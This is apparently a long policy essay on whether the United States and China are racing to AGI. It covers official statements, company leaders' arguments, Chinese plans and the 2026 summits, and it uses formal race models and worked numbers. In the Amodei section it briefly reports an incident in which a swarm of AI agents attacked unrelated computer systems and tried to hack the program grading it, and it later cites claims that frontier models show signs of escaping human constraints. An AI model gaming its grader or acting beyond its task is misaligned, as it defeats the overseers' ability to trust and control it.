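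None of this was about AGI as such, but it does bear on the strong form of inevitability, which holds that the government cannot stop AI. The government used powers it already had to take two leading products off the market. However, it stopped only their sale. Anthropic could still train their successors, which a ban on AGI would have to prevent, and no foreign developer had to stop anything.

The Information reported in November that officials would not disclose how the Trump administration's AI testing framework works (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which abilities would lead the government to hold a model back, or whether anyone has asked what the government should do with a model that looks like AGI.

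### What officials mean by the race

Officials who talk about the race rarely mention an end point. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the biggest risk of AI was China getting ahead. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* that two days later Banks called the race economic, military and moral. At the same event Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could "create superpowers" and compared it to the spider that bit Spider-Man. Mast's comparison comes closest to the advantage claim, but it does not specify what AI would have to do.

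Bessent was more definite in September, when he said, according to the Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This combines the weak form of inevitability with a version of the rival claim. He was predicting what China would do if the United States offered to stop, and China's current AI development is only indirect evidence for that prediction. China's developers would also keep working if they wanted only better factory software, so his statement could be true even if nobody in Beijing is trying to build AGI.

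| Document or statement | Main subject | What winning would mean |
|---|---|---|
| USCC recommendation, November 2024 | AGI itself | Having AGI first |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | General AI leadership | The largest AI industry, and standards that others follow |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | AGI itself, as something to study | Sets no race |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Faster military adoption | Forces that use AI sooner and more widely than an enemy's |
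| Access order, June 2026 | Government access to new models | Sets no race |
| Bessent, Banks and Mast, 2026 | General AI leadership | Staying ahead of China, in ways they left open |

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, explains why the vagueness matters. He lists twelve ways a country can lead in AI, including cyber defence, robotics, manufacturing and integrating AI into institutions, and different countries may lead in each. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters strategically when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance when one side's cyberattacks defeat the other's defences. By that standard, many of the leads that officials worry about may not matter much, and they seldom mention a few that may matter a lot.

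### Amodei's case for slowing down, but only so far

Company leaders argue for the advantage claim more openly than officials do, and Anthropic has been especially active. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, said that access to advanced chips was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Describing access to chips as controllable implies that a government can slow a rival down. In a paper on what 2028 might look like, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and have a substantial lead in compute, but that Chinese laboratories were not far behind in the intelligence of their models.

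According to Semafor, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI might be two years away and that democracies had to move quickly but carefully to outpace autocracies. By September he wanted to slow down, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that graded it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

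His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. If they slowed down more, he says, those projects could pull ahead and "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

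Some arithmetic shows how tight this limit is. Suppose the lead is *L* months and Chinese developers keep their present pace. If American companies slow to a fraction *s* of their own pace, the lead is gone after

*L* / (1 − *s*)

months. With a six-month lead and half the speed, that takes a year. In that year the Americans make six months' worth of progress, so they have gained six months for safety work. Whatever fraction they choose, the time they gain before the two sides draw level is never more than *L*.

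Amodei hopes for "even an extra year or two". By his own rule, that requires a lead of the same length, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Chinese models are not far behind. He also writes that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but slowing down by the full length of the lead would eliminate it. The plan works better if Chinese developers slow down too, either by agreement or because they depend on copying American models. It works better still if export controls, which he supports, have widened the gap first.

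*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, describes halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But Amodei believes governments can control the pace, and he proposes laws to limit how fast AI improves itself. His position is therefore close to the weak form of inevitability, in which AI will come but people can decide how fast.

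Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei skips most of the steps between a better model and military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, trained engineers and units that know how to use them. He also finds it contradictory to fear that AI will escape control at home but assume it will obey Beijing. That objection is too strong, since Amodei says Chinese projects would also risk losing control of their AI, and that domination is the danger if they keep it. The missing steps are a real gap in Amodei's argument, and he wants to prevent the intelligence explosion that might fill it.

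### Zuckerberg's case against slowing down

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in August 2026. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using superintelligence "in the next few years" and wants Meta to offer it free to billions of them. His examples include an AI agent that plans baking recipes for him and his daughter. Planning recipes hardly requires superintelligence in the usual sense, so he seems to apply the word to a wide range of products, much as the government now does.

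Zuckerberg also warned that the United States leads China in chip design but is falling behind in the energy and data centres that AI needs, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg warns China could win AI race, says US needs to accelerate* (2026) reports his argument that any policy that delays American models could let foreign ones take the lead. Bauschard, by contrast, cites estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though definitions of a data centre vary. Both could be right, because Zuckerberg is concerned with how fast each country can build new ones.

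Zuckerberg wants to distribute superintelligence widely and regards a balance of power as the foundation of safety. But if everyone had superintelligence, it would give no state a decisive advantage. The lead he fears losing must then be in something else, such as whose models the world uses, which is a commercial as well as a national advantage.

### What the companies stand to gain

The policies each man recommends would help his company. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that it is winning the race it wants to slow and has spoken of a possible $30 trillion market. A slowdown could help it keep its lead, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Meta is behind, and *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) interprets Zuckerberg's statements as an effort to keep anyone from hindering the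 company while it catches up. *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (eNCA, 2026) presented the August essay as a plan for the United States and Meta to win together. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) groups the essay with others in which AI executives try to establish their company's place in the field.

Commercial interest doesn't fully explain who backed the plan and who opposed it. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI and xAI publicly backed Amodei's proposal within a day, though both companies would seem to have reason to resist a freeze while Anthropic leads. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had dissented two days earlier. Some critics of the plan had no obvious stake in any AI company. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, for example, Leavy (2026) sided with President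 Trump's posts about winning.

A commercial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Officials should worry more that Amodei and Zuckerberg cite the same rival to support different policies. Amodei argues that competition with China limits how far to slow down, while Zuckerberg uses it to argue against slowing down at all. The danger from China does not determine the right speed by itself, because that also depends on how large the lead is and how dangerous the technology would be in American hands.

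### Studies of the race story

Some scholars think the story of the race is itself a danger. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the idea of a race between the United States and China to AGI goes well beyond the evidence about China, and that acting on it could make it come true, as in a security dilemma. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he lists the assumptions behind the advantage claim and accepts that a leader might eventually be able to keep its lead indefinitely. He is therefore mainly calling the rival claim a fiction, and a reader can judge his view of China separately from the advantage claim.

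In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) defines deep hype as overpromising about changes to civilisation so far in an undefined future that almost nobody can check the promises now. He argues that vagueness about what AGI is, what it will do, when it will come and how it will make money keeps investors interested, because no failure ever counts as final. He thinks comparisons with nuclear weapons serve the same purpose. They turn AI companies into strategic assets, justify huge investments such as the $500 billion Stargate data centre project, and help companies shape their own regulation.

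His point about definitions is good, and he could have used the USCC's two-part definition as an example. But his theory is hard to test because he treats both opposition to regulation and support for it as ways for the industry to keep its power. Amodei's call for speed limits and Zuckerberg's warning against them would both confirm it. Some of the promises can be checked. He cites Amodei's 2024 remark that AGI might arrive as early as 2026, and readers can now compare that with Epoch AI's finding that no leading model met Epoch's standard for staff on any of the tasks it set.

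The paper relies on statements its author selected. He does not count how often officials repeated them or compare officials who heard them with those who did not. In a passage about influence, he also misorders two events, placing the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments six days after Sam Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May, even though he dates the letter to March. The letter came about eight weeks before the testimony, so it could have prompted the testimony, but not the other way around.

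Studies of texts can establish who used a phrase first, how its meaning changed, and which assumptions a document contains, but they are much weaker evidence that the phrase caused a decision. An official may borrow a company's words to justify a policy already chosen, or both may have taken them from a third source. Officials can also influence company leaders. In the September essay, Amodei supports his warning about China by saying that he agrees with Bessent.

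To show influence, a researcher would need drafts, meeting records, or interviews with the writers, and ideally a similar decision to compare, one that officials made without hearing the argument. Section 1535 would be a good place to start. Between July and December 2025, someone removed the assumption that America's adversaries are aiming for AGI, but the published texts do not show who did it or why.

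## What China has said and done, and what the two states have agreed

Congress wants its committee to find out whether China is pursuing AGI, and the public evidence is mixed. The Chinese government mentions AGI in its national plan but puts most of its effort into using AI in industry. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. This evidence is not enough to show that China is already trying to get to AGI first, because a government can support AGI research without trying to win a race.

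### What the government plans

In its 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, the Chinese government undertakes to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The same passage promotes AI agents, robots and industry-specific models, and treats practical use as the way to improve them. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary and describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ("AGI-pilled" is slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything.)

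The Chinese term in the plan, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Qian thinks it was safe to read it as general-purpose AI when Beijing used it in 2017, but not now, because the new plan lists general-purpose models separately. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* makes a stronger claim about the earlier period. It covers about 30 organisations working in fields named in the 2017 plan, including brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces, and concludes that China regarded this work as moving towards general AI.

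Prominent Chinese figures outside the government also consider spreading AI through the economy more important than pursuing AGI. Qian cites Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, and Ren Zhengfei of the technology company Huawei. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di contrasts China's pragmatic "AI plus" path with America's bet on a breakthrough, and compares the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. Official support for robots also has an ordinary explanation in China's low birth rate and shrinking workforce.

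China officially aims to lead the world in AI by 2030, in adoption and innovation as well as model quality, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). This ambition is much like that of the American AI Action Plan, and an official in either capital could mistake the other's plan for a bid to reach AGI first.

The Wire China calls it a misconception that Beijing's focus on deployment means China is not AGI-pilled. The objection is sound, because a state can deploy AI and pursue AGI at the same time, and some developers think deployment is itself a route to AGI. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project whose developers expect AGI to emerge from data on all human activity in the city, with each use of the system improving it. They may be wrong, but a foreign analyst who counted the project only as industrial policy would miss that its developers hope to achieve AGI.

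### Laboratories that name AGI as their goal

Company leaders are much more explicit about AGI than officials. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, held a summit called AGI-Next. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the speakers included senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent.

Zhipu has since made the most definite plan. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) reports that its founder, Tang Jie, announced a "Touch High" programme for AGI research in a July letter to employees. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026) lists the programme's four parts: tasks that take an AI hours or weeks, teams of agents that run themselves, models that train themselves entirely, and safety. Two days before the letter, Zhipu had sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about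 US$4 billion), which it plans to spend by the end of 2027. That is a lot for one company, but less than 1% of the planned cost of Stargate, which is spread over a longer period.

By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves its own development, a critical path to AGI. He also warned that it would create new risks for human oversight (Li 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*). In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) had described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in this area. Tencent's chief AI scientist takes a calmer view and calls self-improvement "a very plain idea" (jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

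Qian gives two examples of organizations doing similar work without calling it recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that fed records of its agents' work back into training and found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as a purely commercial company, reported that AI was generating 80% of its new code. Qian doesn't think they are hiding anything, since automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI.

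These statements are good evidence about the companies but weaker evidence about the state, and some also served to attract investors. Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take human-level AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may want AGI without expecting it to give anyone a decisive advantage.

### AGI with a body

Many Chinese researchers also have a different kind of AGI in mind. Qian describes a loop that recurs, with variations, in the work of company founders and state-backed scientists:

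1. A model learns from images and other inputs as well as text.
2. It learns to predict how the physical world will respond to an action.
3. A robot carries out the action.
4. The result becomes training data, and the loop starts again.

Zheng Nanning, a professor who holds a similar view of AGI, briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by President Xi Jinping. The approach suits China, which has many factories that could build and use robots but too few advanced chips. Qian suspects that the shortage helped to shape the theory, and argues that American companies likewise favour a route that depends on computing power, the resource they have most of.

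If AGI requires robots to learn in the real world, an intelligence explosion is less likely. In Ord's model, progress depends partly on the minimum time each round of improvement takes, and a robot cannot test a new way of assembling a car as fast as a program can test new code. A Chinese race to this sort of AGI might therefore be slow and look from outside like a large investment in factories. But not every Chinese laboratory accepts that AGI requires robots. Coding agents are central to Zhipu's approach, and DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots.

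### How close the models are

Zhou Li (2026), in an essay for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, argues that the gap between Chinese and American models keeps narrowing. His evidence includes Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came fourth among 189 models that Artificial Analysis evaluated, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 and an Anthropic model on one cybersecurity test.

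These results are impressive, but rankings change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the Zero Energy cyber range, but its GPT-6 successors did, so a Chinese model that roughly matched GPT-5.6 might be well behind today's best. Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, agrees that China is catching up but sees no sign that it is about to achieve self-improving AI.

A narrow gap shows what China can do, but not what it intends. American analysts made the mistake of inferring Soviet intentions from Soviet missiles, and the Chinese companies' behaviour is a reason for caution about doing the same here. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models Zhou describes. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI would be unlikely to let its companies give their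 best systems to its rivals, though it might allow this while its companies are behind and stop it once they lead.

Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They judge that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. Like Ó hÉigeartaigh, they worry that American talk of a race could start one.

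Even so, Bessent may be right that China will not pause. Rapley expects Beijing to continue at its own pace and tell the Americans to slow down their own systems if they are worried about them. Some Chinese commentators also distrust the motives behind American warnings. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026) argues that costly safety reviews favour the leading companies, which can afford them, and that those companies use the danger to justify building even stronger AI. Anyone in Beijing who shares that suspicion would see an American proposal to slow down together as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

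### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). In one sentence of this long essay, Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

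Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Qing's term, 智能爆发, is a little ambiguous. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, whereas 虎嗅网 uses the more literal 智能爆炸 for I. J. Good's idea of machines that design better machines. The context favours Good's sense, because a few lines earlier Qing describes AI as able to improve itself.

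The essay may not signal a change of policy. Jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view, and Qing does not call for slower development. Qing recommends leaving room for industry to experiment, setting firm safety limits, keeping AI under human control, and beginning international cooperation with less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. Qing also criticises "certain countries" for export controls and for treating AI too much as a matter of national security.

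The essay followed a July commentary on the journal's website, Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame for AI That May Escape Control?* (2026), which discussed the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Zhong wrote that loss of control was increasingly accepted as a real risk, but insisted that the answer was better governance, not a refusal to develop AI. Qing's essay gives a stronger warning about the danger but recommends much the same response. *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), published on the site on 27 November, repeated the warning about human survival, so the editors probably did not consider the original sentence a mistake.

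An essay can matter even if it announces no decision. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the intellectual debate that helps to inspire and shape Chinese policy. Qing's sentence shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion has reached the Party's own press, where officials will read it. Believing in an intelligence explosion could give a government a new reason to fear AI, but also a new reason to want it first. Qing presents the explosion only as a shared danger.

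China has regulated generative AI services since 2023, and Qing calls for a wider system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Such rules could slow companies somewhat, but they would be useful whether or not the government wanted AGI, so they are weak evidence of whether it does.

### From the Washington summit to Shenzhen

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ slightly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promises the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue"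 and puts the next exchange "in November".

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI", as does *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. Xi's officials may have accepted the term only for use with the Americans, or the White House may have overstated what they had accepted. In either case, the name is not evidence that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence.

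The incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding if, for example, one country's AI agent broke into the other's networks without orders. But Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps explains that far-reaching joint action is difficult because both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition.

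Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Trump said that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", a promise of future work with no details. Bessent was more specific about military AI, but his wording varied within a single interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

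The broad version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the narrow one might cover only the decision to launch an operation, after which AI could choose targets without human approval. Neither version would limit how capable an AI system may become. Xi and President Joe Biden had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an agreement covering all military decisions would go much further.

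According to jacquesthibs, China's own record of the Shenzhen meeting is short and adds little detail. Xi had said at the Washington summit that AI must always remain "under human control", which is compatible with Bessent's account but does not refer specifically to weapons.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Established, next exchange by November | Agreed, next exchange in November |
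| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| The name "super intelligence" | Agreed | Official text keeps "AI" |
| Joint guardrails | Trump says the two leaders will set some | Short record with little further detail |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent describes an agreement, in varying words | Short record with little further detail |

Only the dialogue and the incident channel therefore rest on matching statements from both governments. It is unclear whether any session of the dialogue has taken place. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) carried a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, which took the promised "next exchange" to be the leaders' meeting in November. If that is correct, their meeting in Shenzhen fulfilled the promise. If the two governments meant a separate session of officials, neither appears to have announced one. Trump and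 Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have not ended the competition. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips. Two states can agree to keep humans in charge of their weapons and still compete to build better AI, much as the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles.

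### What outsiders cannot see

A published plan is weak evidence against a secret one. Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing is secretly racing to AGI. Say there is a 90% chance that a government would publish a plan centred on industry if it were not racing, and a 60% chance if it were. After reading such a plan, the analyst should lower the estimate to 22%. If a racing government would be just as likely to publish the plan in order to hide its aims, the estimate should stay at 30%.

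Spending, chips and the movement of researchers are harder to disguise than intentions, but they are ambiguous because the same data centres and engineers can produce factory software or progress towards AGI. Analysts who search Chinese documents for American terms may also overlook work like MiniMax's and overreact to a term like 通用人工智能 where it means something modest.

China's intentions can also change before anyone abroad notices. The Five-Year Plan runs to 2030, but the Politburo could decide next month to pool the country's chips in one secret project. Foreign governments might learn of it only when companies stopped publishing models or well-known researchers stopped publishing papers. An American estimate that China is not racing could be correct today and out of date before the next annual report to Congress.

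## When expecting AGI justifies racing: models and arguments

The United States may have to decide whether to race for AGI before it knows whether China is doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in June 2024, in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He admits that he does not know what Chinese leaders intend, but argues that Americans should prepare for an all-out Chinese effort because the loser might never recover.

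### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of ordinary progress. He uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the effect of such a lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and killed 292 people on the coalition's side and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis.

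He thinks such a lead would be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

He thinks China could catch up by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He expects China's leaders to see the importance of AGI once AI's abilities and revenue make it obvious, whatever Washington does. If they won the race, they could replace soldiers and police with robots that never disobey, so neither a coup nor an uprising could end their rule.

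He argues that a country two months ahead of its rival cannot stop to fix a dangerous flaw in its AI, but a country two years ahead can spend six months on the problem and still win. Someone who fears losing control of AI may therefore have a reason to race, at least early on.

Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could provide the same time. The Soviet-American arms control of the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead by cheating, and every signatory would know this.

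Vice President JD Vance, another supporter of racing, has warned that if Americans paused for safety, they could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Arbel and Tokson's *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026). *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, argues that the "Free World" must win the race and avert the existential risks that any winner would still face.

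Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out two further arguments for it. The first is that researchers may need very capable AI systems, to study and to use as assistants, before they can learn to control such systems. If so, going slowly would gain them little. The second is that if AGI can cure diseases, more people will die of those diseases with each year of delay.

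### Whether the winner could dominate a nuclear power

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the advantage claim. He argues that a state with AGI could dominate a nuclear power only with a first strike that destroyed nearly all of its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against those that survived. His argument appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned.

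A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 200 targets and the attacker has a 99.9% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. There is still an 18% chance that at least one survives, and it might carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker couldn't be sure of the 99.9%, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. AGI could make simulations of the attack more accurate, but it would be hard to tell whether it had.

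The defender also has cheap countermeasures. It can add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose routes by flipping a coin. No intelligence can predict the flips without information it has no way to get. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb that arrived by ship or in a smuggler's truck. Russia has already responded to American missile defence by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

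Fearon's best example is North Korea. The United States has thousands more warheads and a far larger economy, yet it cannot safely invade North Korea and has failed to make it give up its weapons. North Korea could still destroy cities even if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar argument about conventional war. Competent enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led to better jamming or simply more netting. Battlefield victories also may not produce the political result the winner wants, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

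Rendall and colleagues reply that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, since the danger could come from something nobody has thought of. But Fearon points out that if we assume AGI could do anything physics permits, racing stops making sense, because no government, including one's own, could be trusted with it. Such unknowns are a reason to assign some probability to AGI giving a decisive advantage, but they are a poor basis for a crash programme.

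Fearon also allows for advantages short of domination. If one side could disable the other's military communications while protecting its own, it might win a conventional war over territory that neither side would fight a nuclear war to keep. For the United States, that could mean failing to defend Taiwan. Such a loss would be serious, but the United States would survive it and could rebuild its forces, so preventing it would justify less risk than preventing the permanent defeat Aschenbrenner fears.

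### An argument for speed that does not depend on winning

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that fast development could make the world safer whoever builds AGI first. She thinks the period before AGI is the most dangerous, because governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. AGI could then help governments foresee how an enemy might interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

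Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed. Governments would have to follow one another's progress through published test results and compute use, but a race gives them a reason to hide this information. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore supports fast, open development, which is quite different from the secure national project Aschenbrenner wants.

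Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in another chapter that speed itself is the danger. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers might once have had months with a new model, but by 2025 they had days or weeks. Some of that change may reflect better testing methods, but Brundage notes that companies still released models with faults they could easily have found.

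### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of how competition reduces safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

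A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own level of safety. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* gains and loses as follows:

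- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s*, and letting someone else win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the extra chance brings in *εse*/*μ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its project is now riskier by *ε*. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the two balance, which gives

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

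| Teams | Enmity *e* | Importance of skill *μ* | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this model, the danger rises with more teams and more enmity, and falls when skill matters more. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

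Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows someone is close behind has to take them too. This result is compatible with Kreps's argument, because she worries that ignorance leads to war, and the model leaves war out. But the openness she proposes could prevent a war while making a catastrophe from the race itself more likely.

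The model gives Aschenbrenner some support, because a longer lead makes the leader more careful. If everyone's capability is known, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader 0.1 ahead takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, while one 0.8 ahead takes eight tenths. But capability in the model is a matter of luck, so the model cannot show that racing produces a long lead, and if both sides speed up equally, Δ stays the same.

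The model also assumes that every team takes part, that the first AI ends the contest and that precautions always slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, which would reduce *e*, and merging projects, which would reduce *n*. They also suggest that teams could agree to be safer than they would be at equilibrium.

### When greater confidence in AGI weakens the case

The choice facing a single government is easier to see in an example, for which all the numbers are invented. Racing raises the government's chance of being first by 0.3. Being first, rather than letting the rival be first, is worth 100. A catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the race itself costs 5. Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives within the planning period, and *r* the chance of catastrophe that racing adds if it does. Racing pays if

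*p* × (0.3 × 100 − *r* × 1,000) > 5.

The table gives the net benefit of racing, after subtracting the cost of 5:

| Added risk *r* | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | When racing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1% (racing makes AGI safer) | 3 | 15 | 31 | *p* above 0.125 |
| 1% | −1 | 5 | 13 | *p* above 0.25 |
| 2% | −3 | 0 | 4 | *p* above 0.5 |
| 4% | −7 | −10 | −14 | Never |

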